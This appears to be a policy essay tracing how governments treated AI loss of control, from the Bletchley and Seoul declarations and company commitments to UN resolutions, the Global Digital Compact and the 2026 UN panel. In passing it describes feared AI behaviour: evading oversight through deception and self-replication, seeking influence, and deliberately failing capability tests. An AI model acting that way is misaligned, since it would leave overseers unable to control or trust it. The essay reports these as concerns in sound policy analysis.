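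Foreign ministries no longer led the talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although diplomats had held one in Geneva two years earlier.

Xi then visited Washington, where he urged Trump to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account, in which Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Xi was now using a phrase about human control that diplomats had written for a weapons forum, though he still mixed it with the language of misuse.

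The two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up the channel and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. The agreement is slight evidence that China's concern about AI safety is real. If China had raised the subject only to win relief from export controls, it would have had little reason to accept an American proposal that did not address them. The evidence is only slight because China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the channel.

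The White House said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But China's State Council kept writing "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump's term covers every kind of AI, so a "super intelligence incident" need not involve a system that outperforms humans.

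Berkowitz also noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. It could help most if an AI system escaped human control. If a system escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would probably take it for an American attack, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. But a government giving that warning would have to admit that it had lost control of its own technology. The Soviet Union delayed telling its neighbours about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and a government racing to develop AI would have at least as much reason to hide an accident.

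In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week, at their third meeting of the year. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

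## The Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about AI at Bletchley Park in England. It was the first text agreed by many states to mention that people might fail to control advanced AI, and it came eight years after Bostrom and Tegmark spoke to diplomats in New York. In May 2024, ministers from most of the same countries met in Seoul and issued a statement that described the danger far more precisely, but China did not sign it.

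### From draft to declaration

Britain decided before the summit to concentrate on two dangers, which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named as misuse and loss of control. The foreign secretary had not drawn this distinction at the Security Council in July.

Britain then sent a draft declaration to the countries it had invited and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The Bloomberg report *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes a version dated 16 October. That version differs most from the signed text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in the sentences about danger.

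| | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the two risks | Misuse and control are "the most significant" frontier risks | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| What could go wrong with control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" and reduce human control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
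| Source of the harm | The models' "most dangerous" capabilities | The models' "most significant" capabilities |

The draft contained the core of Bostrom's argument, that a system may gather power because power helps with almost any goal. The final wording leaves out the system's behaviour, and the word "dangerous" does not appear in the declaration. An AI researcher would recognise the word "alignment", but a minister could take the wording to mean a software fault.

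The signatories accepted that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", so they recognised risks beyond misuse. This wording and the sentence on control preserve an important part of the original warning, but they don't mention extinction or explain how it might happen.

Milligan and Deutsch wrote their article while the talks were still going on, so it does not identify which government objected to the draft. The European Union is unlikely to have objected, because it wanted the text to fit its own AI legislation, including on advanced systems escaping control.

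Most of the Bletchley Declaration is about subjects other than existential risk. The signatories began with the benefits of AI, then listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content as matters that needed urgent attention. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop national policies that could differ by country, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but they accepted no limit on what anyone could build.

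Opinions of the Bletchley Declaration varied. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), from Cambridge, called it an important step forward. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a "rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and pointed out that all 193 members of UNESCO had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. A reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the wording "maybe B+" and complained that it stopped short of mentioning AI takeover or human extinction. The Lowy criticism is fair about the commitments, which were thin, but less fair about the subject, since the UNESCO text was about ethics and not about systems that people might be unable to stop.

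### What delegates discussed

The discussions went much further than the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains notes of the first day's eight roundtables, which it published as summit chair and not as government policy. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the roundtable on loss of control.

Her group agreed that existing systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. It was unclear whether anybody would ever build a system that could substantially evade oversight, but there was too little evidence "to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. The group thought that stronger action might be suitable in the near term, potentially even a pause in some aspects of development, but that a pause would work only if governments could prevent bad actors from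 getting round it.

Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council of human extinction in July, chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. His group noted that nobody can withdraw an openly published model that turns out to be dangerous. Scientists at a roundtable led by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, asked for off switches that nobody could remove. They also wanted AI companies to have to prove that their products were safe.

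Some of these proposals appear in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which lists eight ambitious ideas for later summits but does not include the proposed pause. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments should presume that some models were dangerous until their makers proved otherwise, that officials should test models during training, and that any AI running critical infrastructure should have an infallible off switch.

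Governments were therefore willing to discuss an existential threat but not to sign a declaration that mentioned one. Chair's notes are not binding, so delegates who disagreed with them had no need to object.

### China's place at the summit

Inviting China was contentious. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, judged the decision politically difficult but correct, because it allowed Britain to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed. He argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out would not slow Chinese AI, and that rules could not be called global without Beijing's signature.

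China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models. On the second day Wu attended a closed-door meeting of government leaders, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time, according to the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

China did not join the most practical agreement of that day, a plan for governments to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and France, along with the European Union and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that some Chinese academics went further than their government by signing a stricter statement, which warned of an "existential risk to humanity".

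Officials from other departments, rather than diplomats, did much of the talking on both sides. The United States sent its vice president and its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and "digital ministers" committed their countries to a joint scientific report. Foreign ministries could still cite the declaration later.

### Harris widens the word

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley. In her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she mentioned cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed biological weapons. She said people often called these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger humanity's existence.

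She then spoke of threats that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She asked governments to address the "full spectrum of AI risk".

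In her London speech on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris gave two examples of AI threats to humanity, cyberattacks and bioweapons, both of which involve misuse. She did not mention AI systems that escape human control, although President Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, had listed models that evade human control among its reasons for testing. Commentators noticed that she went on to apply the word "existential" to harms to individuals, such as losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, but her choice of examples was just as important.

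Harris had a sound moral point, since people AI is already harming have a claim on governments now. But her definition of "existential" removes the reason for having the word. Bostrom and Parfit wanted a separate category for disasters that end all later generations. If a wrongful arrest also counts as existential, a government can claim to be working on existential risk when it corrects its facial recognition software.

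The wider usage spread quickly. On the same day, a roundtable at Bletchley led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford recorded that existing AI posed an "existential threat to democracy, human rights" and equality. Six months later, ministers in Seoul opened the safety section of their statement by promising to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks".

### Was the agenda a distraction?

In her speech, Harris addressed a complaint that others made more bluntly. More than a hundred organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling for attention to threats "in the here and now", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, quoted the letter's charge that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same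 corporations that wanted to shape the rules.

Martin wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came. Meanwhile, they paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which criminals and hostile states used every day to steal data and disrupt public services. He feared that officials would repeat the mistake with AI, because their time and money are limited.

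The chair's summary gives the usual reply that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive", which is true in principle but does not show what happens in practice. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on the public. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

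The experiments weaken the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other worries in people's minds. They do not settle Martin's point about how governments divide their staff and budgets. Testing that would require comparing spending before and after the summit.

Martin's own analogy also supports early action. He regretted that nobody had held a Bletchley-style conversation about the internet a generation ago, before its designers built it without security in mind. He also accepted that some monitoring of existential risk was necessary. The remaining disagreement is about how much, which depends largely on how likely one thinks the danger is. He found that people at Bletchley disagreed politely but fundamentally about that likelihood.

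### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

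At Seoul, the leaders made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, and did not mention loss of control. To learn what had changed since Bletchley, an official would have had to read the ministers' statement, particularly its fourth paragraph on safety.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
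| Harm named | "serious, even catastrophic" harm | A "broad range of risks" | "severe risks" |
| Cause | Misuse, or "unintended issues of control" | Not stated | Help with chemical or biological weapons, or a system that evades human oversight |
| Likelihood | Risks "may arise" and are hard to predict | Not stated | Risks "could" arise, and governments need more data |
| Promise | Study the risks, develop national policies, meet again | Cooperate on safety science through institutes | Identify thresholds of severe risk, with proposals before the French summit |

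The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" matters most because it refers to what the system itself tends to do. A government worried only about terrorists would ask just what a model is capable of, because the terrorist supplies the intention. The ministers also wrote of "misuse or misalignment", treating them as separate dangers.

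Similar language had appeared earlier. Biden's order had referred to models that evade control through deception. In March 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing proposed, as one of their red lines, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, 27 governments accepted a text containing a very similar phrase.

China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. New Zealand also endorsed the Bletchley text in October 2024. China's absence is not necessarily why the ministers could be clearer in Seoul, since its own standards committee had warned companies about self-replicating and deceptive models a few months earlier. Evidence about AI had also improved in the meantime, and the smaller change in the subject is easier to explain by the six months British and American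 officials had spent building institutes to test for these behaviours.

Seoul was weaker than Bletchley on the scale of harm. The ministers described how a system might escape, but they used the word "severe" without defining how bad the result could be. At Bletchley, governments had accepted that the harm could be catastrophic but said almost nothing about how it might happen. No summit text covered both the mechanism and the catastrophic scale, and none contained the words "extinction" or "existential".

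### Sixteen companies make a promise

The strongest undertaking in Seoul was a set of voluntary commitments signed by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

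Under the commitments, each company sets thresholds at which the risks of a model would be "intolerable" unless it took adequate precautions. It tests its models, before release and where appropriate during training, to see how close they are to these thresholds, then applies safeguards to stay below them. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It was to publish the whole scheme before the French summit.

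This is a conditional pause, which is more than governments had put in any declaration. But each company chooses its own thresholds, consulting its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. The text does not mention systems that evade control, so a company could satisfy it with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks alone.

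METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared policies published by leading developers. The policies included conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were inadequate. They also allowed for revision, and the companies expressed only an intention to explore outside supervision.

### A test set beforehand

Shortly before Bletchley, a policy paper set out in advance what would count as success. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, first released in October 2023, described three possible outcomes for extinction risk:

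- **Insufficient.** Governments endorse voluntary measures that leave companies to govern themselves, without enforcement and without making them prove that their work is safe.
- **Adequate.** All participants acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk. They agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI (building ever larger models), to require proof of safety first, and to work towards an international regime.
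- **Excellent.** Leaders agree on concrete limits, commit to ending the race to AGI and start work on an international organisation.

Bletchley falls into the lowest category. Its signatories agreed on some common principles, which Miotti had feared they would not do, but they did not acknowledge the risk of extinction or accept any limit. Participants discussed the elements of an adequate outcome, including an existential threat, proof of safety before release and a pause, but then postponed or dropped them.

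Miotti had already criticised the kind of company policy that the sixteen firms adopted at Seoul. He argued that a firm in a high-risk industry must show that its product is safe, whereas these policies let a firm continue until a test shows danger. He added that nobody knew which safeguards would work on AGI, so a promise to apply them was empty. He also objected that companies did not say what they would do after discovering a dangerous model. The Seoul commitments partly met this last objection, but they did not shift the burden of proof to the companies.

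The test is severe. Miotti works for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits, and he recommended a worldwide cap of 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations for training a model. GPT-4, on sale since March 2023, had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), so it had exceeded the proposed cap about twentyfold before the summit met. Even the adequate outcome required every government to endorse a claim that some experts at the summit, including LeCun of Meta, disputed.

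A fairer minimum would have been to acknowledge that the risk could not be ruled out. Teo's roundtable had done so in one sentence, and the signatories could have done the same at no disadvantage to themselves. Bletchley did, however, move 28 states to the third of the four steps, because they accepted a reference to loss of control in an agreed text. In Seoul, 27 accepted a clear one.

### Institutes and a report

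After Bletchley, governments created public bodies to test AI models, starting with the British and American institutes, and gave loss of control of AI as one of their reasons. By early 2025 Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union also had such institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

The Seoul leaders had agreed in an annex to link these bodies, which might share information about models, track incidents and build tests together. Four months later, Belfield listed the resulting network's members as the same ten countries and the European Union. He expected its tests to cover loss of control along with weapons and cyberattacks.

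Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, it is probably safe in that respect, but if it passes, it may or may not be dangerous. This is reasonable for biology but much less reassuring for loss of control, because a system trying to avoid restrictions would have a reason to fail on purpose. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would give a network of institutes the authority to pause development, which the British and American institutes lacked.

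The other product was a scientific report, which Britain had suggested in the papers accompanying the October draft as an annual summary of existing research by experts whom the participating countries would nominate. The British technology department commissioned Bengio to lead it. He delivered an interim version in time for Seoul and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Scholefield and colleagues quote its statement that some experts believe loss of control could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Governments had kept the word "extinction" out of their declarations, but they found it easy to commission and welcome a report that used it because the scientists were responsible for the wording.

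### France signs and changes the subject

France signed the Bletchley Declaration, the testing plan and both Seoul texts, but its own policy barely addressed loss of control. In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a €1.5 billion strategy. Villani wanted France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. His ethical concerns were algorithms that nobody could explain, discrimination and autonomous weapons.

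The French government appointed a new commission on AI in September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, led it. Its members included LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. The commission reported in March 2024, between the two summits, and asked for about €5 billion a year over five years. Its members worried above all that France would fall behind economically, but they also proposed a world organisation for AI.

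One explanation for the French approach is commercial interest. Mistral published many of its models openly, a practice that Zeng's roundtable had questioned, and in November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict European rules for foundation models. But the French approach was already visible in 2018, five years before Mistral was founded. French officials also listened to different scientists. British officials had Bostrom's institute an hour from London, while the best-known French AI researcher, LeCun, rejected the argument that AI posed an existential risk.

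France signed the texts that the summit hosts drafted in November 2023 and May 2024, including their references to loss of control, but it did not make this danger a theme at home. Its case shows that a signature can mean little. In 2025 France hosted the summit and drafted the text itself.

### Paris and New Delhi

Macron hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair and Bouverot as his envoy. He called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It covered access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories commended the safety work and noted the voluntary commitments of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but did not describe any danger of losing control of AI.

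The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds of severe risk ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit agreed on none. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. Unions and campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley, for the opposite reason. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

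India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit, with people, planet and progress as its themes. Bengio's report was the most lasting result of Bletchley. Its second edition came out the same month and covered loss of control in full. The report could be published without every delegation's consent to each sentence.

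## The General Assembly and the Global Digital Compact, 2024

Most of the UN's 193 member states did not take part in the Bletchley Park summit, but each has one vote in the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI and a wider agreement on technology, the Global Digital Compact. Delegates left loss of control over AI out of all three and asked for computing power, training, money and a say in the rules. They also agreed to create a scientific panel, which made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief two years later.

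*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

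On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on artificial intelligence without a vote. More than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Georgia, which had hosted Bostrom's talk, and Finland, which had paid for a study of existential risk, were among the first 55 sponsors.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) warns that the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI could deepen inequality and bias, weaken privacy, distort information, and increase the risk of accidents and of threats from malicious actors. The mention of accidents is the closest it comes to loss of control. It does call for human oversight, but its examples are a review of automated decisions and redress for the people affected.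 Under such a review, someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm could ask a person to reconsider it. The examples don't include approving a missile strike or shutting down a system that resists.

Delegates also encouraged governments to test systems for risks during development and before release, and to let outsiders report incidents. These measures could help people notice a system that evades control, but a government could carry them all out without testing for evasion.

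American officials already had language for extreme AI risks. Biden's executive order, less than five months old, had listed models that evade human control, and the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration. But its diplomats wanted consensus and had consulted more than 120 countries, most of which cared more about development. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, telling the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that mislead voters, and Harris had broadened the word "existential" in much the same way in London. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* also reports Thomas-Greenfield's wish to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". The phrase resembles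 Bostrom's warnings, but she used it to introduce a remark about elections.

China's resolution followed on 1 July, with more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) describes the dangers of AI only as "potential risks and challenges" and calls the eradication of poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. To help poorer countries develop AI, it calls for training courses, joint laboratories, better infrastructure, finance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company is required to share its technology. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation run by developing countries, welcomed the aim of making AI equitable and beneficial to all.

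China wanted the text to call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that also appears in the American resolution, and delegates included it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, left little doubt that he had the United States in mind when he criticised a new American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI. In return, China conceded that open models carry risks as well as benefits, a point missing from the governance initiative that Xi had launched the previous October, though the delegates did not describe the risks.

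Both resolutions apply only to civilian AI. That limit doesn't explain why they omit loss of control, because the early warnings were mainly about systems from civilian laboratories.

### What the advisory body heard

Guterres had formed his advisory body in October 2023, drawing people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its members included Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng, who had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The body published its final report on 19 September 2024.

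The report presents extinction as a belief held by others. The members wrote that they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared unemployment, division "and even extinction", citing the 2023 statement in a footnote. They did not know which future was more likely, so they focused on near-term opportunities and risks. They went a little further on control, writing that nobody understood the inner workings of AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution.

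The Secretary-General's technology office also ran a survey for them. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. Damage to the integrity of information ranked highest, with 78 per cent concerned or very concerned. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category whose examples included loss of human control, ranked second from bottom, with about 42 per cent.

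The short horizon partly explains the low ranking, since an expert who feared losing control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have ticked "not concerned". More surprisingly, experts from outside the UN's Western group rated unintended autonomous actions higher than experts from within it, with averages of 3.28 and 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only one of the other 13 categories showed a wider gap in that direction. The experts came from the UN's own networks, so they were not a random sample, and they answered for themselves rather than for governments. Still, the result counts against the view that only rich countries worry about losing control of AI.

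### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should eventually inspect work on superintelligence. Guterres told reporters in June that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He asked his advisory body to consider the functions, form and timing of such an agency.

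The members decided against recommending a new agency for the time being, citing governments' limited appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

They also explained the limits of the comparison with nuclear energy. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials and a well-defined set of processes, and states control much of the equipment. AI is a loose term for many techniques, which both companies and governments use. The members expected AI weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

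This objection works well against an agency for all AI, but less well against the one OpenAI's leaders had in mind, which would have covered only the most capable systems. Training those systems takes very large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a laptop running a small model. Inspection gets harder after training, because a model is a file that people can copy. Inspectors also have no reliable instrument for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims, whereas they can weigh uranium.

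The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described three developments that might change its mind about the need for an agency: the prospect that somebody would develop "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI systems, the release of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs that superintelligence was emerging. An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

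The members wrote that AI is fast and opaque, so a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They proposed that experts watch for emerging threats and report on them. That is sensible, but they did not say how much evidence of uncontrollability would be enough, and the decision would still belong to governments that had shown little interest in an agency.

### The Compact

Three days after the report came out, on 22 September 2024, leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit in New York, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Diplomats from Sweden and Zambia had led the negotiations on the Compact. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

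The Pact opens with a warning about rising catastrophic and existential risks, many of them caused by human choices, but the leaders did not connect this warning to AI. In the Compact they acknowledged that emerging technologies were creating new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and that people must oversee technology. A delegate could read those phrases as covering Bostrom's argument or as referring to privacy. The Compact does not meet the test for the third step, which requires an agreed text to refer to the danger.

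| Text | Who led it | Loss of control | Existential or catastrophic risk | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, March 2024 | United States | Not named | Not named | Testing, safeguards, help for developing countries |
| Resolution, July 2024 | China | Not named | Not named | Training, infrastructure, technology transfer, finance |
| Advisory body's report, September 2024 | Experts chosen by Guterres | Named as a possible reason for a future agency | Extinction, as a view others hold | A panel, a dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a fund, a data framework and a small UN office |
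| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, for all members | Not named | Named in the Pact, but not in connection with AI | A panel, a dialogue, skills and computing for developing countries |

The states that signed at Bletchley still held the same views, but they were now negotiating with more than 150 others that had never discussed the subject. The process was about development and human rights, and no state needed the phrase to achieve its aims.

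### The argument from development

A health ministry in a poor country may want software that helps nurses read X-rays and works in a language few technology companies support, but lack the computers, data and engineers for it. Patients there will die this year who would have lived in a richer country. On this view, unequal access is the certain harm, and no theory about superintelligence is needed to predict it.

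There is some evidence for the gap. The advisory body cited an analysis of AI projects for development, funded largely by American foundations, which found that only 10 per cent of the grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. In August 2024 it asked experts to rate the benefits of AI so far, from 1 for none to 5 for transformative. Their average rating for AI's contribution to scientific discovery was 3.3 in richer countries and 2.1 in poorer ones.

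The argument is stronger still about who gains from talk of distant risks. Rules against those risks usually take the form of licences, limits on computing power or restrictions on publishing models. A large American company can afford a licence, but a university in Nairobi may not be able to. A limit on the size of new models does most harm to countries that have not yet built any. Developing countries have seen something similar under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five states keep their weapons while the others promised never to acquire any. The five have yet to deliver the disarmament they promised in return. A government that remembers this may suspect that those who are ahead are using "safety" to protect their lead.

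In the Assembly's annual debate in September 2023, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, complained that a few nations still shaped the agenda and defined the norms. He said that those who make the rules must not subjugate those who have to follow them, and that the world must never repeat the unfair distribution of Covid vaccines. He was speaking about the international order as a whole, but the same complaint could easily be made about AI. A year later, at the summit that adopted the Compact, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for balanced global regulation of technology that preserved national sovereignty.

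Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave more attention to the dangers in the same debate in 2023. He expected AI agents to soon negotiate with each other and with people, and feared that AI-guided weapons would leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. He wanted an inclusive global dialogue at the UN. His concern was war, but Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, led the discussion of loss of control at Bletchley six weeks later.

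The reply to the development argument also starts from fairness. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California could spread through networks everywhere, and countries with the weakest defences would probably suffer most. They would have had no say in building it and no share of the profits. Climate change has followed this pattern, and the advisory body used it as a warning about AI. Making poor countries bear a catastrophe they did nothing to cause is at least as unjust as leaving them without the benefits of a technology. Mozambique had drawn that conclusion at the Security Council in 2023, when it offered to support a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

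This reply has a practical weakness. A government with no AI companies has nothing to regulate and can't test a frontier model. Its vote is almost its only influence, and it could reasonably use that vote to seek computers and training, which it might get, rather than to address a danger it can't reduce alone.

The two aims conflict less than the argument suggests. The advisory body's proposed fund would have paid for small and medium-sized models, such as ones that advise farmers in their own languages, and a limit on frontier systems need not affect these. The aims do conflict over open models, which give poor countries cheap access to AI but can't be recalled if they prove dangerous.

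The IAEA also offers a way to combine the aims, because its founders built it on a trade in which states accept inspections and in return get help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. The advisory body thought an eventual global mechanism for enforcing red lines might include a similar bargain, with shared research and benefits. Developing countries would then have something to gain from an agency that could inspect laboratories. None of the Assembly's three texts contains this trade, since states promised access without asking anyone for restraint.

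### The panel and the Dialogue

The Assembly took eleven months to agree how the new bodies would work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. The panel issues an annual summary report and thematic briefs, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its remit excludes military AI, and states have no right to edit its reports or briefs.

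The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. Its agenda covers safe systems, skills, human rights, open models and "robust human oversight". The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, at which states could also share information about serious AI incidents, but the Assembly chose one and did not list incidents among the topics.

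Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want the panel's assessments to take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. States had written a balance between these needs into the panel's rules, which require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. It first met on 3 March 2026.

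The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlighted an estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He separated loss of control from misuse, a distinction the Assembly's delegates had not made. The panel's most useful point for diplomats was that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may lose their chance to act.

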